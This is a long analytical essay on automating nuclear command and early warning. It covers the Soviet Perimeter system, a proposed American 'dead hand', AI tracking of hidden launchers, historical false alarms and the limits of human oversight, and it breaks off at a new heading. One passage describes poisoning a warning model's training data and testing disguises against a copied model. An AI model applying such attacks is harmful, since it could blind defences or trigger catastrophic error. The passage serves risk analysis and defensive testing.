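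### How Perimeter works

From Leonid Brezhnev's time on, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. The fear grew in the early 1980s, when the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, later told American interviewers that the missiles could not reach most Soviet launchers, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

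The Soviet answer was Perimeter. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the most careful account of the command procedure around it. Most public detail about the sensors comes from Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system. Together they describe these steps:

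1. In peacetime, the command network physically cannot carry a launch order. In a crisis or after a warning, the leaders send a "preliminary command" that makes it able to. Because this is not an order to fire, Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is not very high.
2. The same command authorises a reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.
3. Sensors look for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
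4. If they find them, the system checks its links to the General Staff's war room. If the links still work, and Thompson's estimate of 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can give the order is still alive.
5. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing most of the chain of command.
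6. If the officers decide to fire, they launch command rockets that carry radio transmitters. In flight, the rockets broadcast launch orders straight to the surviving missiles, so it doesn't matter if the crews in between are dead.

The system's existence is well established. In the early 1990s, Blair described a "dead hand" bunker south of Moscow, and The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but possible. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on duty, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Ryabikhin dates its introduction to 1986, while an article on Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012) gives 1985. Reports that the system runs on artificial intelligence are unconfirmed, according to Ryabikhin, and a system designed around 1980 could have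 checked its conditions with simple rules.

### Did anyone build the automatic version?

The fifth step is disputed. In the version often called the Dead Hand, the command rockets launch without an officer's approval as soon as the sensor readings and lost communication links meet the conditions. Former Soviet officials gave contradictory answers about this step when a Pentagon contractor interviewed them in the early 1990s.

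Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized", according to the interview summary in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. But nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told Hines and colleagues that an automatic system was in place and that nobody would need to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

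Other witnesses also disagree. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work, while several others said the trigger was deployed for use in crises.

A document from the time is better evidence than memories recorded years later. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, a senior party official for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the complaint and concludes that the Soviet Union never built the system. Belyakov was writing at about the time Perimeter entered service, so he presumably did not consider Perimeter fully automated.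 Surikov also testified that the system he designed was not built, and he had little reason to deny it if it had been.

The automatic trigger therefore probably never went into service, though the evidence doesn't prove this. Podvig wrote in a 2025 paper that the command system never operated in this mode and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. But he added that outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. If their orders were to fire whenever three lights came on, they would have exercised less judgement than their presence suggests.

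### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider an automated retaliation system of its own. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time a president would have to respond to an attack. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning at all, perhaps to destroy the command system before a larger attack.

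They considered three other remedies and found drawbacks in each. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it retaliated. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could station fast missiles close to its rivals, leaving them as little time to respond as it had, in the hope that they would negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response from those the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

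Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a system could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a program learns the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose. Their proposal still caused alarm. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button.

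Five years later they described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each stage, and a human would step in if they didn't.

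The plan's afternoon of scenarios would be good preparation for a president, whether or not anyone built the automatic mode. Presidents do not take part in the military's nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, so one might otherwise face the decision for the first time with missiles in the air.

They say their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has chosen every response beforehand. But the software would still have to decide which scenario it was in. Suppose the president had chosen a large response to an attack on American cities and a limited one to an attack on remote missile silos, and a single warhead then headed for a naval base on the edge of a city. The president may never have thought about this case, and the software's choice of the "closest" scenario could determine whether millions die.

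Perimeter was also meant to wait for explosions and the loss of the leadership, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could respond to incoming weapons before any had landed. That would be launch on warning without a person to question whether the warning is real. The argument that automation lets leaders wait therefore supports Perimeter much better than the American proposal.

### Submarines, false triggers and secrecy

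O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the new Russian weapons had not changed the balance. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although they may not know where it will land. The Poseidon torpedo might threaten a port but not the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska, which is far inland. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Whatever Russia destroyed on land, some American missile submarines would be at sea and able to retaliate.

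Submarines protect the weapons but don't ensure that anyone can order their use. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly say that this is the problem they are trying to solve. O'Brien answers that people can solve it more cheaply, with mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters like those Britain gives its submarine captains. Pre-delegation would serve the same purpose. The main thing a machine adds over these options is that it cannot refuse, but the chance that a captain might refuse would do little to reassure an attacker who has to worry about every submarine at sea.

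A false trigger is the most serious risk. O'Brien points out that an enemy would try to feed the system misleading data before a war and attack its sensors and links once the war began. Unlike a Go program, which always has the exact position of every stone, software in a nuclear crisis might have to interpret a dead link without data showing whether a warhead, a hacker or a power cut had caused it. If it launched by mistake, nobody could recall the missiles.

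Perimeter's designers reduced this danger by requiring both explosions and silence from Moscow. But a nuclear accident could meet both conditions during a conventional war if bombing had already cut the links. People might recognise such an accident. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Korobushin's reassurance about earthquakes applies only in peacetime, since the system would be on in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

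Automation is worth this risk only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than the yearly chance of a false trigger, assuming a war begun by mistake would be as bad as one begun on purpose. Nobody knows either chance. Suppose American submarines and backup commanders already keep the yearly chance of a surprise attack down to one in 100,000. Even a perfect deterrent could remove only that chance, so the chance of a false trigger would have to be lower still. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about 300,000 years without a failure. A state facing a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of attack would have more to gain, but it would still need about 3,000 years.

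This comparison helps explain why some former US officials think Russia has more reason for such a system than the United States. The Soviet Union relied more heavily on land-based missiles, partly because its geography made submarines harder to deploy. It also lacked radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had less time to confirm an attack. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their command network and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively, and therefore leaned towards striking first. If he was right, a system that made them more willing to wait could have made both countries safer. Podvig is less convinced that they felt pressure to strike first, because their plans required only a small part of the force to survive.

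Critics also say that a secret system deters nobody, a point the film *Dr. Strangelove* made in 1964. Belyakov apparently agreed, since the proposal he defended included notifying the adversary, which Moscow never did. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Secrecy defeated the aim of frightening Washington, at least until news of the system got out, but it did not matter if the aim was to calm Soviet leaders, who knew about Perimeter.

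Lowther and McGiffin would avoid this problem by announcing that the system is on. But an announcement during a crisis could easily look like preparation for war. The enemy might also doubt that the machine was in control, and would have no safe way to find out.

### AI that searches for hidden missiles

Until recently, states considered automation mainly because they feared for their leaders. AI could make them fear for their weapons too. States protect some of their nuclear weapons by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that move around the countryside. Satellites and other sensors collect far more data than analysts can examine, and software might make hiding much harder if it could recognise a launcher in a radar image and link it to radio traffic and earlier sightings. An enemy that could find every weapon could try a disarming strike, an attack that leaves the other side nothing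 to retaliate with.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes Shanahan describing continuous AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces as "especially destabilizing". The article links such monitoring to "left of launch", a policy of using sabotage, cyberattack or bombing to stop missiles before they take off. A 2019 US missile defence review included attacks on launchers alongside interceptors. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned at the time that Russia and China would not accept the American description of such plans as defensive.

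China has particular reason to worry about a first strike. It has far fewer warheads than the United States, and because it promises not to use nuclear weapons first, its deterrent depends on what survives an attack. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND wrote in 2018 that both China and Russia appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten the survival of their nuclear forces. Missile defence makes the fear worse, because an attacker that missed a few launchers could hope to shoot down the missiles they fired.

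An attacker that finds a mobile launcher may still fail to destroy it. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrives. The attacker would have to track the truck and redirect the warhead in flight, or cover a large area with warheads. Crews can also use tunnels, decoys and bad roads that satellites pass over only at intervals. Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and most light, and AI cannot detect sounds that sensors have not picked up.

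The attacker also needs to be almost certain of destroying each launcher. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will destroy them all only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99%, this rises to about 37%, and to have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it needs about a 99.9% chance for each launcher. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If better tracking reduced the survivors to 5%, they could destroy about 27 targets, which would probably still deter any sane government.

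The independence assumption makes the defender look safer than it is, since an attacker that learned to tell decoys from launchers might find most of the launchers at once. The defender also cannot see how well the enemy's software works, so it may plan for the worst. Tracking could therefore increase the demand for automation long before a disarming strike became possible. Tracking could also sometimes calm a crisis. Rhombus, an American company that sells forecasting software to the military, says it helped to defuse a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

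Perimeter would be a poor answer to the fear of a disarming strike, because its rockets can transmit launch orders only to missiles that have survived. A government that expected to lose its missiles would want to fire them before the enemy's warheads arrived, either by launching on warning or by automating the launch as Lowther and McGiffin propose. Using more decoys, moving launchers more often and keeping more submarines at sea would address the same fear by helping the weapons survive, with no risk of a false trigger starting a war.

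## Would AI reduce false alarms of attack or add to them?

A state that plans to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive depends on its warning system being right. AI would probably reduce routine false alarms, since trained software is good at sorting noisy data. But several of the most alarming false warnings had causes that nobody had anticipated, and AI would help less with those. If one model interpreted the data from every sensor, it could also introduce a new kind of error, in which it misreads all of them at once.

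### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960 the new missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD's command centre in Colorado. The radar had been operating for only a few days and had picked up the rising Moon. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and a radar that sends many pulses a second can register that late echo as a quick one from something much closer. The Air Force Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* says NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where missiles would land followed it. The history doesn't record how soon they dismissed it.

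*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) makes the same popular claim as Orlando, that the warning was 99.9% certain. The official history gives an alarm level but no percentage, and nothing in it suggests that anyone came close to acting.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. The satellites and radars showed no attack, and officials dismissed the alarm after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which introduces a set of declassified documents, calls that account a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow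 got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next false alarm. NORAD checked its lines to other headquarters by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

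*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Pavel Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At 2.25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although no sensor had detected a launch. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Another screen, probably the Pentagon's, later showed 220 missiles that had already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called one conference and then a higher-level one, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first reading. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and bomber crews started their engines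 again.

Officers told the Senate inquiry that they had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at each headquarters showed a different attack. Podvig finds it hard to explain why anyone called the second conference if the error was recognised so quickly. He also notes that a chip that inserted 2s doesn't quite account for the six missiles that one screen showed on 6 June, or the 9,000 that another had shown for a few seconds on 28 May. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, though later engineering studies still concluded that it was the cause.

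Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's auditing office, said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be true, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but many steps short of an attack.

The date of the best-known story from these two years is uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, and then, in a second call, that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which suggests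 1979, but the hour and the number of missiles fit June 1980 better.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received a false warning from a Soviet satellite that the United States had launched a missile, followed by warnings of four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. This can happen near the equinox, when the Sun can line up with the base and the satellite. They call this a guess, but it fits with what apparently happened the next year, when the Soviet Union added a satellite that watched the same bases from a different angle.

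Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He knew the satellite system well because his main job was to fine-tune its software. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. These accounts don't give the length of the episode, but radar would have detected real warheads about 15 minutes after the satellites did, so the uncertainty should not have lasted much longer than that.

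Petrov told the General Staff that the alarm was false, which took courage, but he may not have saved the world by keeping it to himself, as the popular story has it. Forden and colleagues think the system may have passed the warnings to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered officers there calling him for more information. Orlando writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the alarm. But under the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, even a warning that the leaders believed would have led at most to the preliminary command, not to a launch.

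On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar at Olenegorsk tracked a research rocket off the coast of Norway that was on its way to study the northern lights. On radar it looked like a four-stage missile, with a height and range similar to those of a Trident II, which American submarines carry. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew didn't know about it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The radar was working properly, but the crew needed to know about the launch to understand what it showed.

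Aides brought the nuclear briefcase to President Boris Yeltsin. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, describes "a few minutes" of tension. The headline of Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* presents the episode as a close escape from nuclear war. EUCOM's more modest description is safer, because there is little public record of what Yeltsin said or considered.

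### What an alarm is worth

In most of these cases people dismissed the alarm partly because a second source of information did not support it. Some arithmetic shows how much that is worth. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a sensor catches 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. Over a million days there would be about one attack and ten false alarms, so the chance that an alarm means attack is

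(0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 9%.

Now suppose leaders act only if two sensors agree. If the sensors are fully independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days, and a double alarm will be real more than 99.9% of the time. The pair will also miss about 0.2% of attacks, up from 0.1% with one sensor. But if a single fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day can fool both sensors, false double alarms will be about as common as attacks, and only about 50% of double alarms will be real.

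AI could reduce the number of false alarms that each sensor raises by itself. The table shows what happens if it cuts them to a tenth and changes nothing else.

| Arrangement | Chance that an alarm is real | Same, with a tenth of the separate false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Two sensors that a shared fault can fool | 50% | 50% |

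AI that improved each sensor would help a state with one sensor a lot, but would barely help a state whose two sensors share a fault, because that fault would cause nearly all the remaining false alarms from both sensors at once. If the AI itself introduced the shared fault, an alarm from both sensors, which the state could previously rely on, would be no more likely to be real than false, even though each sensor had improved.

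The assumed rate of false alarms is probably generous. Hart and Goldwater list four times in 1979 and 1980 when the United States called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. That is about one every five months up to the date of their report. If each conference counts as an alarm and the chance of attack was one in a million a day, only about one alarm in 6,000 would have been real.

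The chance of attack also changes from day to day. If it rises to one in a thousand during a crisis, an alarm from the single sensor is real 99% of the time, though the sensor is no better than before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes people's scepticism in 1979 to low tension. A model that sees only satellite and radar data cannot take tension into account. A model that also reads the news could, but it would be more likely to call an ambiguous signal an attack in a crisis, when a false alarm does the most harm.

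### What AI could sort, and what it has never seen

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American warning centres held 3,850 of the brief conferences at which duty officers assess a possible missile event. Only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater explain that there were so many conferences because the satellites compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier Soviet launches, and other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar signals. A system sensitive enough to catch every missile also picks up many of these other signals.

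Trained software could reduce this burden. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to discard false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also thinks AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and notice when a sensor's readings suggest a malfunction. Engineers have thousands of real missile tests, satellite launches and equipment faults to learn from, so they can find out whether such a program works.

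Engineers have no real examples of a nuclear attack to train a model on. A program that answered "no attack" every time would have been right at all 3,850 conferences, so a perfect score on that record wouldn't show that a program could detect an attack. Engineers can add simulated attacks to the training data, but the model then learns what its designers expect an attack to look like. In 1979, test software put that kind of simulated attack on officers' screens. A model trained on such simulations might have rated the false attack as more likely to be real than the officers did.

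Lin makes a similar point about bad data in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writing that people can recognise a system's bad answers only if they have some independent truth to test them against. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) agreed that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high and such truth is scarce. Yet they counted early warning among the low-stakes uses. They seem to have had in mind the rule-based software that already combines sensor data, but that software can also report an attack that isn't happening, and the stakes of such a false alarm are extremely high.

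Unfamiliar conditions are a related problem. After the Moon alarm, engineers stopped the computer from receiving the Moon's echoes. Then electrical noise from vehicles and test equipment near the antennas set off false reports. Once they had fixed that, satellites and pieces of satellites set off alarms at Thule and at a second radar in Alaska, until another modification stopped them in July 1961. Each fix worked, but the next false alarms had a different cause. A model trained on the first two causes would have had no examples of the third. It might still have given a confident answer, because a classifier doesn't automatically flag data unlike anything in its training.

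The Soviet satellites were in their first autumn of service when sunlight triggered the false alarm, so a model trained on their earlier data would have had no example of that alignment at an autumn equinox. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concedes that nobody can build a system to cover all exceptions. Lin argues that AI is no better than people at dealing with such unknowns, and that people can sometimes guess at them. Petrov doubted the alarm because five missiles made no sense as a first strike, a reason that came from thinking about war, not from the satellite's data. A modern language model could probably produce the same reason if asked, but it could also produce reasons why an enemy might start with five.

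An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who handled the random numbers of June 1980 so well could have coped with a real attack that began with planted false data. With AI, an enemy could start planting false data years before an attack. The workshop's participants warned of data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data. These might teach the model to dismiss one particular kind of launch. An attacker with a copy of the model could also test disguises in private until one worked, which is much harder to do against a room of officers. But officers are easy to deceive in other ways, and software may catch some tricks they miss.

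### One model for every sensor

American planners have long tried to avoid shared faults by using both infrared satellites and radars, which rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud may register as a burning engine on an infrared satellite, and the Moon may register as a warhead on a radar, but neither would cause a false alarm on the other type of sensor.

This protection can fail later, where the data are combined. In June 1980 SAC had two displays of submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the satellites and coastal radars and one fed by NORAD. For missiles from Soviet silos, the radar data reached SAC only through NORAD. So when the display showed 2,020 of these missiles, SAC had no radar feed of its own to check the number against. Its duty officer also had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After the June alarms, new orders required him to compare the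 two sources first under most conditions.

A single AI that combined all the sensor data would recreate the problem of 1980 and make it harder to spot. A bad update or poisoned training data could make it misread the satellite and radar data at the same time. Copies of the model at several headquarters could make the same mistake, so officers who called each other to compare readings might not discover it.

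The model could also hide the signs of a fault. Officers recognised the attack reported in 1980 as nonsense because they saw the raw numbers jumping about. If an AI had turned those numbers into a well-written assessment of a growing attack, the strangest details might have disappeared. Podvig adds that calling NORAD might not help if NORAD didn't know how the software had produced the assessment. Officers might also fail to question the assessment, since people often trust a machine's warning too much.

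Engineers could keep the satellite and radar warnings more independent by giving each system its own model, built by a different team, and by letting officers see the original data. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same mistakes, but a fault in one model would no longer corrupt both warnings.

### Would AI have caught these errors?

Supporters of AI in early warning can make a good case from the same history. Software that checked whether an object moved like a missile might have rejected the Moon, which took 20 minutes to climb from one beam to the next. Software that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data would have rejected the false numbers in June 1980 almost immediately, before any bomber crew started an engine. A model that tracked the Sun's position might have flagged Petrov's satellite alert as a likely reflection. And a language model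 that read official notices could have matched the rocket off Norway with the announcement made a month earlier. In each case, the information needed to dismiss the alarm existed, and software could have found it faster than people did.

The 1979 alarm is the hardest for this case. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulation for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains all the signals of a real attack. But the result would depend on where the AI got its data. A model that read the contaminated data inside NORAD's computers would have detected an attack, while one connected directly to the satellites and radars would have found no missiles, as the people who checked the sensors did. Lin's example is therefore more an argument against one way of connecting AI to the warning system than against AI as such.

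The supporter's argument also benefits greatly from hindsight. Software that would have caught the Moon or the reflected sunlight is easy to describe now that everyone knows about them. The engineers could have written simple rules for both if they had thought of them, and they added such rules afterwards.

Most of the fixes for past false alarms didn't need AI. NORAD built a separate site for testing software to keep test data out of the live system. It also changed the message that had carried the zeros, added error checks, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. The Soviet Union added a second viewing angle. In 1995, a list of announced launches on the desk at Olenegorsk would have helped as much as a language model. A government that compares AI with the old system should also compare it with these cheaper repairs, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

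People also dismissed all five alarms without AI, so the most AI could have done was save time and prevent some risky precautions. A supporter can fairly answer that time matters, because the alarm of 3 June lasted longer than a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive, and a slow recovery would have been far more dangerous during a crisis. The historical list also leaves out the false alarms an AI would have created, and nobody can say how many there would have been.

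The past errors best support using a program that looks only for reasons to doubt an alarm. It would have its own access to the sensors and could not raise an alarm or remove one from the officers' screens. Such a program could have helped in most of the five cases and could not have started any of them. But it could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. If they followed its advice and it was wrong about 1% of real attacks, the single sensor in the example above would in effect catch about 98.9% of real attacks instead of 99.9%. A state that can retaliate from submarines could accept that risk more easily than one that relies on launching its silo missiles on warning.

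### Evidence that would settle the matter

Governments could run a much better test than outsiders can, because they hold the sensor recordings. They could replay years of raw satellite and radar data through a proposed model and compare its results with those of the current software, the crews and the cheaper repairs. The test should count missed launches as well as false alarms, because a model can always be tuned to reduce one by allowing more of the other.

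The most informative version would leave one cause of false alarms out of the training data and then test the model on it. Engineers could leave out reflected sunlight, for example, and test the model on the conditions that fooled the Soviet satellite. If it rejected false alarms from unfamiliar causes as well as familiar ones and still caught the test launches, sceptics would have good reason to accept it as an aid to sorting. If it did well only on causes it had already seen, it would offer little protection against new ones.

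A second test would look for faults that affect how the model reads both radar and satellite data. Engineers could corrupt the radar data and check whether the model's reading of the satellite data changed too. A team playing the attacker could try to poison the training data or disguise a launch. If a single failure made the model misread both sources, that would be strong evidence against connecting it to both.

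Better records would also help. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no log of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, though it believed there were two or three a year. Participants at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American method for judging proposals to use AI in nuclear command.

These tests could show whether AI improves the sorting of common events. They cannot show how it would respond to a real attack, because no recording of one exists. They also cannot show that shared faults are rare enough. With the figures used above, a double alarm would be 99% reliable only if shared faults occurred less than about once in 100 million days. Demonstrating that would take more than 800,000 years without a shared fault, by the rule of three. A state that wanted two independent warnings would therefore have to keep the AI out of at least one of the paths between its sensors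 and its commanders.

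## Does a human in the loop still decide?

Keeping AI out of one warning path helps only if somebody uses that path to check the software's conclusions. A government can keep a promise that a person will approve every important step even if that person approves everything. Automation bias could lead someone to do this without anybody intending it.

One way to judge whether a person controls the outcome is to ask whether they would still approve the machine's recommendation if it were wrong. If they would, the machine has in effect made the decision.

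### Four conditions for real control

A person can tell the two cases apart and act on the difference only if they have time to check, information that has not passed through the machine, some understanding of how the machine reached its conclusion, and the freedom to refuse.

A person has enough time to decide only if it allows a useful check. In Blair's worst case the president has six minutes, which is enough to ask whether the radars confirm a satellite warning but not to have anyone re-examine the satellite data. Conventional war may allow even less. An article on British military AI in War on the Rocks (2026) cites reports that officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds reviewing each target that an algorithm had identified. A person could hardly do more than read the recommendation in that time.

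Extra time is of little use to a president who sees only the software's conclusion and so cannot tell which warnings are false. Refusing one warning in ten at random would prevent a tenth of the mistaken launches, but also a tenth of the replies to real attacks. With independent information, such as a radar reading that the software has not processed, the president can identify the false alarms and refuse those.

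To understand the software, the president needs to know what data it used, how old they are, and which kinds of error it doesn't check for, but not the mathematics. Nobody can learn this during the emergency call, so the president must have learned it earlier or have an adviser on the line who did. Shanahan warns that leaders in a crisis may be too rushed to ask what part AI played in the reports they receive.

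Presidents have more freedom to refuse than anyone else in the chain of command, since nobody can make them launch. But refusing is harder if a general tells them that the silo missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes. For people lower down, hesitating delays a launch that needs their approval, but it has the same effect as approving if the system fires unless somebody stops it.

A president in Blair's worst case is therefore free to refuse and may have independent information, but has little time and probably little understanding of the warning software. Most of this was true before anyone proposed adding AI. AI could make the president's position worse by replacing raw readings, which an expert adviser can question, with a finished conclusion.

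### Soldiers who trusted the machine

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts the best-known military case, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook two friendly jets for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing Kevin Main and David Williams of the Royal Air Force and Nathan White of the US Navy. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements. Two incidents at that rate imply only about eleven engagements, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

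Patriot's maker, Raytheon, described the system as having "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An override of that kind puts the crew on the loop rather than in it, despite Raytheon's wording.

The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Still, there was reason to train crews to act fast, because a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may die.

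The crews also lacked good independent information. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

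Those operators may not have been ready for a greater role. For twelve years, the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

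The crews' trust was only part of the cause. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017), introducing a report on Patriot by the Army psychologist John Hawley, called the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures". *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootings as one of four cases for a different theory, which traces military accidents to how armed forces buy systems and develop their software. The two explanations are largely compatible, because the Army's choices determined both which errors the machine made and how prepared its crews were to notice them.

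These findings are valuable because they are about trained soldiers in a real war. But investigators studied Patriot because it had killed friendly airmen, and nobody has published a count of the times a crew doubted the machine and rightly held fire. The shootings therefore show that a human override can fail, but not how often.

### Nine thousand members of the public

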